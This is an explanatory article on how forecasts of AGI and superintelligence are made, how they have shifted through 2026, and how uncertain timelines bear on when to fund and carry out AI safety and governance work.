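# How expectations about future AI shape research, development and governance today

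## What are long-horizon AI developments, and why do they matter to decisions made now?

Long-horizon AI developments are advances in artificial intelligence that have not yet happened and that nobody can date. Their consequences would be so large that people already make decisions with them in mind. Most discussion concerns machines that can do the bulk of human work, machines that outdo the best human experts, and AI systems that build their own successors. Forecasts of when these will come range from next year to the next century. Legislators, companies, funders and researchers still have to choose what to regulate, build, pay for and study now, and many of those choices depend on which forecast they believe.

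### AGI, superintelligence, recursive self-improvement and timelines

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most economically valuable work at or above human level across a wide range of fields. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) use roughly this definition in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the research organisation RAND, and it is close to the one in OpenAI's charter. They acknowledge that it is loose because it doesn't specify which tasks count or how many make "most". In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) define AGI as AI that outperforms at least 90 per cent of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks. Dan Hendrycks and colleagues use tests from human psychology to assess models across ten domains of intelligence, and give GPT-4 a score of 27 per cent and GPT-5 a score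 of 57 per cent. "Transformative AI" is defined by its effect on the world instead of by comparison with people, and that effect must be at least as large as that of the agricultural or industrial revolution.

These differences can shift a forecast by decades. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers that Sarma and colleagues discuss, the median estimate was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour. The two events are defined in nearly the same way, except that full automation also requires employers to use the machines. Part of the gap probably comes from the wording of the questions.

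Superintelligence is AI that is better than the best human experts at virtually all tasks. The idea goes back at least to 1965, when the mathematician I. J. Good described an "ultraintelligent machine" in similar terms. *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) quotes his argument that such a machine would leave human intelligence far behind. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine better than people at all intellectual activities would also be better at designing machines, and it could design one even better than itself. Good called this an "intelligence explosion".

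That argument relies on a process now called recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build more capable successors, which then do the same. People disagree about how much AI must contribute for the term to apply. In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reserves the term for a system that designs and develops its successor with full autonomy, and says it had not reached that point. Other companies count any contribution of AI to its own improvement, according to an Associated Press report published by ABC News, *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?* (2026). By that definition, recursive self-improvement began years ago, because programmers have long used one generation of models to write code for the next.

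In *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, a survey of the research, Wen (2026) defines improvement as recursive when a gain makes the system better at producing further gains. Repeatedly optimising a model does not qualify by itself. Wen found studies in which systems meet this definition in limited settings, but none that establishes reliably accelerating improvement. In September 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude was leading 26 per cent of its model research and development, meaning that Claude could carry out most of a task from a high-level prompt while people supervised. Salvaggio asks what the "self" in self-improvement is, which is relevant here because what improves at present is a company of people and models working together.

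An AI timeline is a forecast, ideally a probability distribution, of when a stated AI capability will arrive. The shape of the distribution often matters more than the headline year. Suppose two forecasters both give AGI a 50% chance of arriving by 2040, but one gives it a 20% chance by 2030 and the other gives it 1%. Although their headline year is the same, they would disagree about most of the precautions worth taking in the next four years.

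### Capability, deployment and transformation

Sarma and colleagues separate three dates that "AGI by 2030" can refer to, even with a fixed definition of AGI. The earliest is when a system with the capability first exists, probably inside the company that developed it. Outsiders may not know, and even the developer may struggle to confirm it, since benchmarks measure performance on narrow tasks better than broad real-world competence. The second is deployment, when companies build the capability into widely used products and workflows. The third is transformation, when the effects begin to show up at scale in productivity, labour markets, national security or relations between states. A computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045 may therefore both be right.

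How much time will pass between an AI system's development, its deployment and its wider economic effects is an open question. American manufacturing began to adopt electric power two to four decades before productivity rose across the sector. Sarma and colleagues caution against relying too heavily on that precedent, citing ChatGPT, which had 100 million users within two months of its launch. That figure shows how quickly people began using the tool, but not how long factories, hospitals and ministries will take to reorganise their work around it. Sufficiently capable AI might shorten that reorganisation by helping with its own introduction. Law, regulation or strategy can also delay deployment by keeping a finished system inside the company that made it.

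The date that matters depends on the decision. A model that can break into computer networks is dangerous as soon as somebody has it, so the timing of security measures has to depend on when models gain that capability. A labour ministry can watch employment figures and has more time to adjust. In RAND's 2024 exercises simulating a crisis over advanced AI, participants' policy recommendations varied widely with how they defined AGI and how much time they believed they had.

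### How a distant event can bear on a present choice

Most future events can be dealt with later, but an event with an unknown date matters to decisions made now if responding to it takes a long time, if a chance to influence it will disappear early, or if it would change the value of present work. MacAskill and Moorhouse discuss cases of all three kinds.

Some measures have a long lead time, which is the time between starting a measure and its taking effect. Suppose a government wants inspectors at work in 2032 who can examine frontier models, the most capable AI models at a given time. If recruiting and training them takes four years, the government must start in 2028 and can't wait for evidence that arrives in 2031. Treaties and new institutions also take years, and MacAskill and Moorhouse doubt that even superintelligence would necessarily speed up the negotiations much. Official procedures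 can be slow even in an emergency, when officials are under far more pressure to act than a forecast would put on them. In 2020 the US drug regulator held a key meeting on the first COVID vaccine almost a month after the trial results came out, possibly because the rules require at least 15 days' public notice.

A technical standard is easiest to change early, before many products depend on it. One example is the set of rules by which AI agents, programs that act on a user's behalf, identify themselves to one another. A committee can easily rewrite these rules while only a few products follow them. Once thousands of companies have built on them, a change means rebuilding all of that work, so the early choice is very hard to reverse. This is known as lock-in. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare such infrastructure with the early protocols that shaped the internet. They also point to space law,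 where the last significant international agreement has stood effectively unchanged for nearly 60 years.

Some opportunities exist only while people are uncertain about the outcome. The United States and China could in principle promise each other now that whichever reaches superintelligence first will share the benefits. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that each side should prefer a guaranteed 20 per cent of the resulting power and resources to a 20 per cent chance of all of it. Once one side has won, it no longer has this reason to sign, however skilled or fast the diplomacy.

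Expected advances in AI can change the value of research done now. A chemist who searches by hand for drug candidates may be doing work that AI will soon do far faster. If so, the search matters only until the AI arrives and produces far more results, though it could still help patients who fall ill before then. The same expectation can make other work more valuable. Good data collected now could let developers train a useful model sooner, so the chemist might do better to build a data set.

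These examples depend on different dates. The inspectors have to be ready by the time a dangerous capability exists. The standard becomes fixed once it is adopted, so the deadline for shaping it is deployment or earlier. The chemist needs to know when drug-discovery AI will reach the laboratory, which could happen well before AGI, however AGI is defined.

### The older division into near-term and long-term

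Researchers who study the effects of AI on society have often divided the issues more simply, into "near-term" and "long-term". Near-term issues included data privacy, biased algorithms and accidents with self-driving cars. Long-term issues at first mostly concerned superintelligence, and later also included lasting effects on international security and the balance of power. In 2018 Seth Baum described a similar split between people, whom he called "presentists" and "futurists". Relations between the two camps were often hostile, and some on the near-term side called the other side's concerns a distraction.

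Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020), in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, argue that the labels run together four separate questions:

- how advanced the AI systems in question are;
- how far in the future their effects on society lie;
- how certain and well understood those effects are;
- how extreme they are.

Each answer is a point on a scale, such as date or capability, and writers often switched between scales. For example, Miles Brundage's 2017 guide to working in AI policy defined near-term issues by date, as those society is already dealing with, but long-term issues by capability, as those that arise only or mainly with much more advanced AI.

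One result of this confusion is that people overlook some problems. An algorithm already in use may entrench an injustice that lasts for generations, but this case fits neither the near-term nor the long-term camp because the system is current and the effect is remote. The same is true of the way today's data-intensive applications are changing what people expect of privacy. Prunkl and Whittlestone also thought that the field had neglected the medium term, such as what whole sectors might look like in five to ten years.

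The other problem is that people argue past each other. In 2016 the computer scientist Oren Etzioni answered the philosopher Nick Bostrom's warnings about superintelligence with survey data showing that experts did not expect it soon. Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell replied that Bostrom's argument had never depended on superintelligence being imminent. Prunkl and Whittlestone think the real disagreement was about how important the risk was and whether anyone could usefully work on it yet. Andrew Ng, another prominent AI researcher, had expressed the doubt about useful work more directly when he compared worrying about the risk to worrying about overpopulation on Mars.

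On their account, certainty and extremity have less to do with time than with motive. People who want to work on well-understood problems will lean towards present systems, while those who care most about the largest possible harms must accept more speculation. Moral views also matter. Someone who believes the worst off have first claim on our help may well choose to study AI and global inequality, whatever they think about the arrival of AGI.

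Prunkl and Whittlestone accept that the four questions are not fully independent, since very large effects are often also speculative. This overlap is probably why the two clusters looked natural and why people still use them. *Setting the AI Agenda* (2024), a study of Swedish media, coded concrete risks in the near future as "short-term" and hypothetical or existential ones as "long-term", which leaves no obvious place for a concrete risk twenty years off. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) gives the example of Aidan Gomez, head of the AI company Cohere, who used "long-term risks" and "doomsday scenarios" interchangeably.

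The two camps are now mostly called AI ethics and AI safety. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, collected 3,555 papers from the two fields and had a language model score how far each paper engaged with the other side. They classed 95.4 per cent as disengaged. Some of that must be ordinary specialisation, since a paper on bias in lending has no need to mention AGI.

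### How the horizon has moved

In 2020, prominent forecasts put much more advanced AI decades away. An influential model by the researcher Ajeya Cotra gave a median of about 2050, and users of the forecasting site Metaculus gave about 2070. By early 2026 the Metaculus figure had fallen to roughly 2033. In May 2026 Jack Clark of Anthropic said in Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) that, more likely than not, an AI system would be able to make a better version of itself unaided by the end of 2028. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues went further that November in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026). Barring a deliberate slowdown, they expect AI that a company would prefer to the best human research team to arrive in 2027, and they put the chance of AI that beats top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028 at 35 to 65 per cent. Their biggest single source was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D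 Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), an outside evaluation of how far AI is speeding up the company's research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. These forecasts concern different events, and any of them may be wrong. But on the shortest of them, superintelligence could arrive during the term of the US Congress elected in November 2026, which ends in January 2029, about two years before a four-year course for inspectors starting now would finish.

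## How well can the arrival of advanced AI be forecast?

Nobody can yet tell whether a forecast of AGI is right, because AGI has not arrived. Anyone judging such forecasts has to look at how people produce them and how well the same people have forecast smaller questions that have since been answered.

### Asking people

The simplest method is to ask AI researchers for a date or a probability and report the median answer. In the best-known example, a 2023 survey by Katja Grace and colleagues, the median date was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task and 2116 for full automation. Sarma and colleagues note that a similar survey in 2022 had given 2060 and 2164. The medians had therefore moved 13 and 48 years earlier in a single year.

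Slow adoption by employers can hardly explain the whole 69-year gap between the two 2023 medians, 2047 and 2116. Employers would have to keep paying people to do work that machines do better for much longer than they took to adopt electric power. The wording of the questions probably accounts for much of the rest. Even when the definition stays the same, rephrasing the question can shift the estimate by 10 to 15 years. Quoting either median alone would still be an accurate report of the survey.

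Newer panels ask narrower questions. The Forecasting Research Institute published the first results from its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) in November 2025. The median expert expected AI to be comparable to a "technology of the century" by 2040, but the experts disagreed widely on specifics. Asked whether AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem (a famous mathematics problem with a $1 million prize) by 2040, a quarter of them put the chance at 81 per cent and another quarter put it at 30 per cent. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, cites a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers whose median date for such a result was about 2054. By Todd's account, AI seems to have solved one of the problems in September 2026.

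Forecasting platforms take predictions from anyone and combine them. Metaculus scores its users on accuracy, while others, such as Manifold, run markets in which people bet on the outcome. These platforms react to news faster than annual surveys do, and Metaculus has a good record of calibration, meaning that events its users rate at 70 per cent happen about 70 per cent of the time. But that record comes from questions that resolve fairly soon. A question about AGI also needs concrete criteria for settling it, and these usually describe something easier than AGI. Sarma and colleagues think this makes the platforms' dates earlier than those from surveys. In betting markets, few people want to tie up money for decades, so a wealthy trader with a stake in AI could move the price.

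Skill at ordinary forecasting may not carry over to AGI at all. In one tournament, superforecasters (people with excellent records on short-term questions, mostly about world events) and subject experts still disagreed substantially after debating AI risk for months. The same doubt applies to AI systems that make forecasts. Alexander (2026) writes in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that these systems now equal or beat the best humans on traditional questions, such as who will win an election. Researchers still have to find out how well they do on less traditional ones, such as how the election result would change the chance of a stock market crash.

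### Extending a trend

Instead of asking people for a date, a forecaster can extend a trend until it crosses some threshold. The difficulty is choosing the threshold.

In her 2020 model, Biological Anchors, Ajeya Cotra estimated how much computation the human brain performs, used that to estimate how much a developer would need to train a comparable AI system, and projected when a developer could afford it. The resulting median date was about 2050. Estimates of the brain's computation differ by orders of magnitude, and nobody has shown that matching it would produce general intelligence.

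An error in the threshold matters less when computing power grows faster. If developers use *g* times as much computing power each year as the year before, overestimating the threshold by a factor of *k* delays the predicted date by log *k* / log *g* years. The computing power used to train frontier models has grown four- to sixfold a year since 2010. At fivefold growth, a thousandfold overestimate delays the predicted date by about four years. If money or electricity ran short and growth fell to 1.5-fold a year, the same error would delay it by about 17 years. Analysts who put recent trends into models of this type get central estimates of around 2030.

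In 2023 Tom Davidson added a feedback loop to forecasts of advanced AI, in which AI that does part of the research speeds up the arrival of AI that can do all of it. Under a wide range of assumptions, the step from AI that helps a little to AI that can replace researchers may take only a few years. How long it takes depends mainly on how easily AI can substitute for human researchers, which is also what people disagree about most.

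The evaluation group METR measures ability more directly, by the length of the tasks that AI agents can complete. It hired programmers and timed them on a set of problems. One problem, speeding up a tool for testing trading strategies, took people about eight hours, according to the newsletter Understanding AI. A model's "time horizon" is the length of task, measured in human working time, that it completes in half of its attempts. The horizon rose from about two seconds for GPT-2 in 2019 to about three hours for GPT-5 in 2025, doubling roughly every seven months.

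Since then the pace seems to have picked up. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted several curves to past data and checked how well each predicted data held back from the fit. It found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures of capability. But progress is getting harder to measure with METR's tasks. *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress* gives 12 hours as the longest horizon at the time of writing, which was close to the most the tasks could measure, and longer tasks are increasingly expensive to build and check. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (November 2026) that the abilities most relevant to AI research were also getting harder to measure.

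Even with a perfect measurement, the forecaster has to decide how long a horizon is long enough. If the horizon is five hours today and the threshold is a year of human work, or about 2,000 hours, reaching it takes between eight and nine doublings. That would take five years if the horizon doubles every seven months, and a little under three if it doubles every four. With a threshold of three years of work, it would take six years at the slower rate and nearly three and a half at the faster one.

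### One group's revisions

The AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, publishes its revisions and the reasons for them, so outsiders can see how such choices change a forecast date. In April 2025 it released *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over all coding and then develops into superintelligence during 2027. Todd notes that this was a modal forecast, meaning the single most likely path, and that the authors' median dates were later.

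Most of the group's later forecasts concern an "Automated Coder", AI so useful that the leading company would rather dismiss its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. In November 2026 the group switched to a harder milestone, the "Superhuman AI Researcher", which a company would prefer to a team of the world's best human researchers. The table gives the median forecasts of two members, Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland.

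| Date of forecast | Milestone | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| January 2026 | Automated Coder | late 2029 | early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Automated Coder | mid-2028 | mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | Automated Coder | November 2027 | January 2030 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | 2027 | 2027 |

In early 2026 the AI 2027 scenario looked too fast. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that the quantities they could measure had advanced at about 65 per cent of the predicted pace. At that rate, the rapid climb to superintelligence would come between late 2027 and mid-2029.

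The dates then began to move earlier again. In April, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) gave several reasons in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, including results from new models and a revised version of METR's test. Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the time horizon's doubling time from 5.5 months to 4. He also lowered the horizon he thought an Automated Coder would need, at an 80 per cent success rate, from three years of human work to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. There are data behind the new doubling time, but the lower threshold is mostly a judgement about one model.

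By August the group wanted an alternative to the time horizon, partly because nobody knew which horizon corresponded to an Automated Coder. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) turned to "coding uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up programmers. Their simple version assumes that uplift minus one grows exponentially. Kokotajlo used a present uplift of 2, a doubling time of five months and an uplift of 20 for an Automated Coder. Uplift minus one then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes a little over four doublings, or 21 months, and puts the Automated Coder's arrival in May 2028.

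The weak point is the estimate of present uplift, the factor by which AI multiplies productivity. In an April survey, Anthropic's employees estimated their own uplift at about 4. A METR experiment found an uplift between 1.04 and 1.2, which is probably too low because developers who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. People can also misjudge their own uplift. In a 2025 METR trial, experienced programmers were 19 per cent slower with AI tools but believed they had been 20 per cent faster.

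The August update also gave ranges, and these differ much more than the medians do, although the three forecasters share a model and see much the same evidence. Kokotajlo put the middle 80 per cent of his probability between January 2027 and April 2030. Brendan Halstead's range was January 2027 to January 2050, and Lifland's was June 2027 to October 2070. Less than three months later, all the authors expected the harder milestone in 2027, although Lifland had given even the Automated Coder only a 10 per cent chance of arriving by June of that year.

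### The evidence from inside Anthropic

METR's researchers spent 11 weeks between August and October 2026 on the assessment of Anthropic that prompted much of the November change. They interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, staffing and AI use. Chan and Huamani (2026) reported for the Associated Press, in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, that METR relies on donations and takes no payment for such work, though AI companies give it access to their models.

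Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes the central measurement, which uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines many benchmarks. Since October 2025 the score has risen 1.9 times as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025 (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other ways of analysing the benchmarks give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. Including models from other developers lowers the estimate to 1.4, perhaps because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because its models are less specialised for benchmarks than its competitors'.

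METR concluded overall that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, stresses that it is unclear how well this applies to messier work. The researchers were confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the change. They guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80 per cent of the current acceleration, and that other causes had mattered more in late 2025.

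Lifland and colleagues inferred from these figures that AI was speeding up progress at Anthropic to 1.7 times the historical rate. METR did not make this estimate, but a rough calculation comes close to it. A pace of 1.9 is 0.9 above the old level, and 80 per cent of that is about 0.7, which gives 1.7. If the pace were 1.4, the speed-up due to AI would be only about 1.3, and at 1.1 it would almost disappear. A factor of 1.7 would be a big effect, because it applies to the company's overall progress. That progress also depends on computing power and on experiments that take time to run, so AI would have to make the staff much more than 1.7 times as productive.

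In August, Kokotajlo's version of the group's model, the most aggressive of the three, gave less than a 4 per cent chance of a speed-up that large by November. It appears to have happened anyway, so either the model or the measurement is wrong. Lifland and colleagues looked mainly for faults in the model but reached no firm conclusion about what they were. One of their new estimates keeps the model but discards every simulated future that doesn't match the 1.7 figure, which gives a median arrival date of February 2027 for the Superhuman AI Researcher. Their simpler extrapolations give dates from July 2027 to mid-2028. Several of these extrapolations rely on Anthropic's data about its own work, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it first appears.

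Outsiders will find it hard to settle the question because Anthropic redacted parts of the report. The company had the right to remove non-public information, and said it did so to avoid helping other AI developers. METR was able to publish a table showing which important evidence it could and could not discuss, and says much of the hidden material had several plausible interpretations. Readers have to take the 80 per cent largely on trust, though they can still argue about how to analyse the benchmarks.

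### How past forecasts have turned out

Older forecasts of advanced AI have a discouraging record. Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala studied 95 predictions of when AI would reach human level. Expert predictions looked no different from those of non-experts, or from past predictions that had already failed. Forecasters also tended to place human-level AI 15 to 25 years ahead, whenever they were writing. Sarma and colleagues, who report these results, caution that the data set was small. Most historical predictions were also informal and had vague targets.

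Those failed predictions had AI arriving too early. In October 2026 Todd scored forecasts from the previous 18 months and found that most people had made the opposite mistake. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but still underestimated it, and company leaders were a little too optimistic. Some of the forecasts were Todd's own, made on the LEAP panel, and had been more bullish than most of the panel's.

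| What people forecast | Forecast | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Score on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, by end of 2026 | 32% (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, by end of 2026 | 23% (Todd) | 53% by end of 2025 |
| METR time horizon at 80% success, by end of 2026 | 3 hours (most forecasters) | reached in April 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI help, by end of 2025 | 4% (most forecasters) | 5.7% |
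| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, by end of 2026 | $90bn (superforecasters) | $100bn by July 2026 |

Todd gives two explanations for his own misses. In early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, and he often guessed halfway between the fast trend and the slow one. He also misread how test scores grow. On many tests a rise from 2 to 4 per cent takes about as much progress as a rise from 10 to 20, so a low score can quickly become a high one. Most forecasters did correctly predict that AI would not yet have large effects on GDP or employment.

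The misses are less independent than a table makes them look, because most of them follow from one wrong assumption, that the fast trend would fade, and all of them come from the same 18 months. The FrontierMath results have a separate weakness, since OpenAI paid for the test's development and had access to most of the questions and answers. That can't be the main explanation for the scores, though, because AI has since solved problems to which nobody had the answer. The boldest forecast also isn't always the best. *AI 2027* came closer than most forecasts but still predicted faster progress than occurred. By August 2026 the AI Futures Project judged that events were moving at 70 to 90 per cent of the scenario's pace. None of these results shows how far a high test score is from AGI.

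### Which signals are worth relying on

In an April 2026 review, Sarma and colleagues ranked the signals that people commonly use to forecast advanced AI. They graded each signal on how consistent and independent it is, not on how well it predicts a date. They rated three as highly robust: the growth of computing power, the scale of investment, and the shift towards earlier dates across surveys, platforms and models. They placed scaling laws, the regular improvement in models as developers add computing power and data, in the middle because the pattern might stop holding. They ranked specific dates and forecasts of economic effects lowest.

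The top grade for investment needs some care. Microsoft, Google, Amazon and Meta together spend more than $300 billion a year on AI infrastructure, which is evidence of what they believe. Yet a company may also spend because it fears falling behind a rival, and a forecast can attract the money that helps it come true. The shift in timelines may deserve a lower grade than it got. Forecasters and AI companies share social networks and incentives, as Sarma and colleagues themselves observe, so some of the agreement between methods probably comes from people influencing one another. The remaining evidence is still substantial, because timelines from surveys, forecasting platforms and models based on computing power have all shortened since 2020, and AI has recently passed many milestones that forecasters thought were years away.

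Forecasts can give a planner a direction and a wide range of dates. The range is usually more useful, and the planner should put little weight on any single year. For example, if a programme began in August 2026 and needs four years to take effect, Kokotajlo's forecast from that month put the chance that an Automated Coder would arrive before the programme was ready at over 90 per cent, and Lifland's put it at a little over half. Their medians were more than two years apart, but either probability is a strong reason to ask whether part of the work could be ready sooner. Lifland also left a 10 per cent chance that the milestone comes after October 2070, so the planner should be wary of any measure that would be ruinous if AI advanced slowly.

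## When is it better to work on a future problem now, and when later?

In his 2014 essay *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk*, published with the Global Priorities Project, the philosopher Toby Ord asked how the value of work on a distant danger depends on when people do it. He focused on existential risk, the risk of a catastrophe that ends humanity or permanently ruins its prospects, and advanced AI was one of his main examples.

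### What early work loses and gains

The further away a threat is, the less people know about its form and about what would reduce it, so an hour of work close to the event is usually better aimed than an hour spent decades earlier. Ord calls this nearsightedness. Someone who spends ten years making self-improving AI safer may find out at the end that a different danger mattered more, that regulation would have helped more than research, or that ordinary AI researchers would have solved the problem anyway.

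Some work is worth more if it's done early, though, and most of it isn't aimed directly at the threat. A field that is training the wrong kind of specialist gains more from finding out in its second year than in its twentieth. Ord calls this course setting. Skills acquired early stay useful for longer, and money invested early can pay for more work later. He thought an hour spent recruiting people to a cause could well produce a hundred hours of later work, at least until the cause had reached everyone likely to join. But a movement that grows too fast may lose its values or collapse.

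Research can also have what Ord calls serial depth, meaning that each stage has to wait for the one before, as with the floors of a skyscraper. Hiring more people at the end can't make up for a late start. He was least sure of this factor, because the business examples he knew of involved a couple of years at most.

He guessed that specific research done too soon could be worth less than a tenth of the same research done later, while early growth or course setting could be worth ten times as much. He therefore recommended spending the next decade mostly on building capacity and choosing a direction. Some technical research should still start early, to find out whether the risk was credible and to make it a respectable academic subject.

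That advice assumed AGI was 25 to 35 years away. Ord used a survey of 174 experts whose median date for roughly human-level AI was 2040, or 2050 among the most prominent researchers. If AGI arrives in 2030 instead, money invested now at a real return of 3 per cent a year will have grown by only about 13 per cent, and a student recruited this year may still be studying. Nearsightedness is also a weaker reason to wait, since the systems that matter will probably resemble those researchers can already examine.

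### Adding up the possible dates

When the date is unknown, a planner can work out what a project would achieve on each possible date and weight the results by probability. The amount of good that a given effort would do if advanced AI arrived at a given date is its leverage. The project's expected value is the sum, over all the possible dates, of probability times leverage:

*value = p₁L₁ + p₂L₂ + p₃L₃ + …*

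The table shows how many percentage points each of two hypothetical projects would cut from the risk of catastrophe if AGI arrived at the end of the year shown. Project A repairs a weakness in current AI systems and is ready in a year. Project B builds a new research field and takes six years.

| | 2027 | 2035 | 2045 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Project A | 1.0 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Project B | 0 | 0.9 | 0.8 |

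A's benefit declines with later dates because the systems will be different and somebody else would probably have made the repair by then. Suppose the three dates have probabilities of 50, 35 and 15 per cent. A is then worth 0.5 × 1.0 + 0.35 × 0.4 + 0.15 × 0.2 = 0.67 points, and B is worth 0.35 × 0.9 + 0.15 × 0.8 = 0.435. With probabilities of 20, 45 and 35 per cent, B is worth 0.685 and A 0.45. If the two later dates split the remaining probability in either of these ratios, the projects are equally good when 2027 has a probability of about 35 per cent.

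Planning only for the most likely date can lead to the wrong choice. If the three possible dates have probabilities of 40, 45 and 15 per cent, the most likely is 2035, and B would do more than twice as much good as A if that date proved correct. But across all three dates, A has the higher expected value, at 0.61 compared with 0.525 for B.

A team that can do both projects also has to choose which to do first. If it starts with A, it can still finish B in seven years, well before 2035, but if it starts with B, it will have nothing ready until the end of 2032. This is a reason to do the short project first even when AGI is probably far off, unless the long project can't wait, for example because the people who could found the field are about to take other jobs.

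Ord applied similar reasoning to his own career in *Broad Timelines*, published in March 2026 by Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI. He had once thought it was too late to write another book, because a book takes about five years to have much effect. But he put the chance of world-transforming AI arriving within five years at only 1 in 5, so the book would keep about 80 per cent of its expected value. He guessed that people whose best option takes five to ten years to have much effect should stick with it about half the time, since a person's best option is often several times better than the next.

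The discount is much larger for someone who accepts the AI Futures Project's estimate of a 35 to 65 per cent chance of superintelligence before 2028, since a book begun now would lose at least that share of its value. The book might still be worth writing if the author's other options were poor.

### When a funder should spend

Funders have to make this choice every year, because money they don't spend can earn a return. Cook and Corlouer (2022), in *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*, built a model to find the best spending schedule. The funder tries to maximise

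*U = ∫ p(t) Q(t) e^(−dt) dt,*

where *p(t)* is the probability density of AGI arriving at time *t*, and *Q(t)* is the chance that it goes well if it arrives then. The last factor reduces the value of later success by about 2 per cent a year, to allow for other catastrophes that could make the work useless. This is the same sum as before with a continuous range of dates, except that *Q* depends on everything the funder has spent up to that point.

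The model has a single funder who can buy safety research or influence over AI developers. Both have diminishing returns. Doubling a year's research spending increases that year's progress by only 23 per cent. Half of any influence is gone after 2.8 years. Unspent money grows by 20 per cent a year at first and by 8.5 per cent in the long run. The chance of success follows an S-shaped curve, so extra preparation raises it a little at first, then a lot, then a little again.

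The table shows roughly what share of its capital the funder should spend each year between 2022 and 2030.

| Median date for AGI | Safety is easy | Safety is of medium difficulty | Safety is hard |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2030 | 25% | 30% | 35% |
| 2040 | 18% | 12% | 8% |
| 2050 | 15% | 10% | 5% |

Harder problems call for faster spending if AGI is near and slower spending if it is far away. The S-shaped curve probably explains this. A funder with little time has to spend quickly to reach the steep part of the curve at all, while one with decades can save until it can afford to get there. Actual spending at the time was at most 3 per cent a year, below every figure in the table.

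In the model, a year of clear warning before AGI, during which the funder can spend a fifth of its money, makes success much more likely. It also slightly raises the best rate of spending before the warning, so it isn't a reason to save more. When AGI is probably near, saving in case it arrives late makes sense only in unusual cases, such as when success is unlikely soon but much more likely after a few decades of preparation.

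The percentages are fragile. The model has about 40 adjustable inputs, and Cook, who estimated them, reported spending at least five minutes on each and sometimes no more. It also assumes the funder can't change the arrival date. Cook and Corlouer thought its biggest weakness was its poor handling of research funded by others, which matters most on long timelines. Saving also turned out to be riskier than the model assumed. They counted $32.3 billion as available to effective altruism, the movement behind much of the funding for AI safety. More than half of that was Sam Bankman-Fried's fortune, which vanished when his company FTX collapsed less than three weeks after they published.

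*How do AI timelines affect the urgency of working on AI safety?* presents a rival model in which the recommended spending rate never exceeds 5 per cent a year, even if AGI comes early. Its author says the model isn't correct. In both models, shorter timelines call for faster spending, but for a median date of 2030 the recommended rates differ by a factor of at least five.

*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) studies timing over a much shorter period, the 18 months in which an AI company's models go from automating coding to outperforming top experts. The company divides its computing power between improving its models, making them safer and serving customers. If it takes extra computing power for safety from serving customers, it should take more near the start, because safety knowledge gained early reduces the danger in every later month, and customers get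 more out of each chip as the models improve.

In Gan's baseline scenario, such a schedule cuts the chance of catastrophe from an assumed 75 per cent to 51 per cent, or to 14 per cent if the starting risk is assumed to be 25 per cent. Earlier economic models by Charles Jones and Leopold Aschenbrenner can instead favour putting more into safety as society grows richer. One reason for the difference is that in Gan's model, learning about safety depends on the share of computing power it gets, not the amount, so a company gains nothing by waiting until it has more chips. If the amount mattered, the case for starting early would be weaker.

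### Do short timelines deserve extra weight?

Many people who work on AI risk think that effort does more good if AGI comes soon, so they should give short timelines more weight than their probability alone would justify. *Allocating risk mitigation across time* (Cotton-Barratt, 2015) gave an early version of the argument. If AGI comes early, only people already working on its dangers can help, so each of them accounts for a larger share of the total effort than if it comes late, when many more people will have had time to contribute.

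Cotton-Barratt assumed that the chance of solving a problem of unknown difficulty rises with the logarithm of the effort put into it. The value of extra work is then inversely proportional to the total effort, so an extra researcher adds a tenth as much to a problem that gets ten times the attention. In 2015, he compared AI arriving within 20 years, by 2035, with AI arriving in the 50 years after that, using median estimates from colleagues at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. They estimated that early AI was 0.22 times as likely as late AI, that present work was 1.5 times as well suited to early AI, and that the late problem would receive ten times the resources. Multiplying these gives 3.3, so work aimed at early AI was about three times as valuable.

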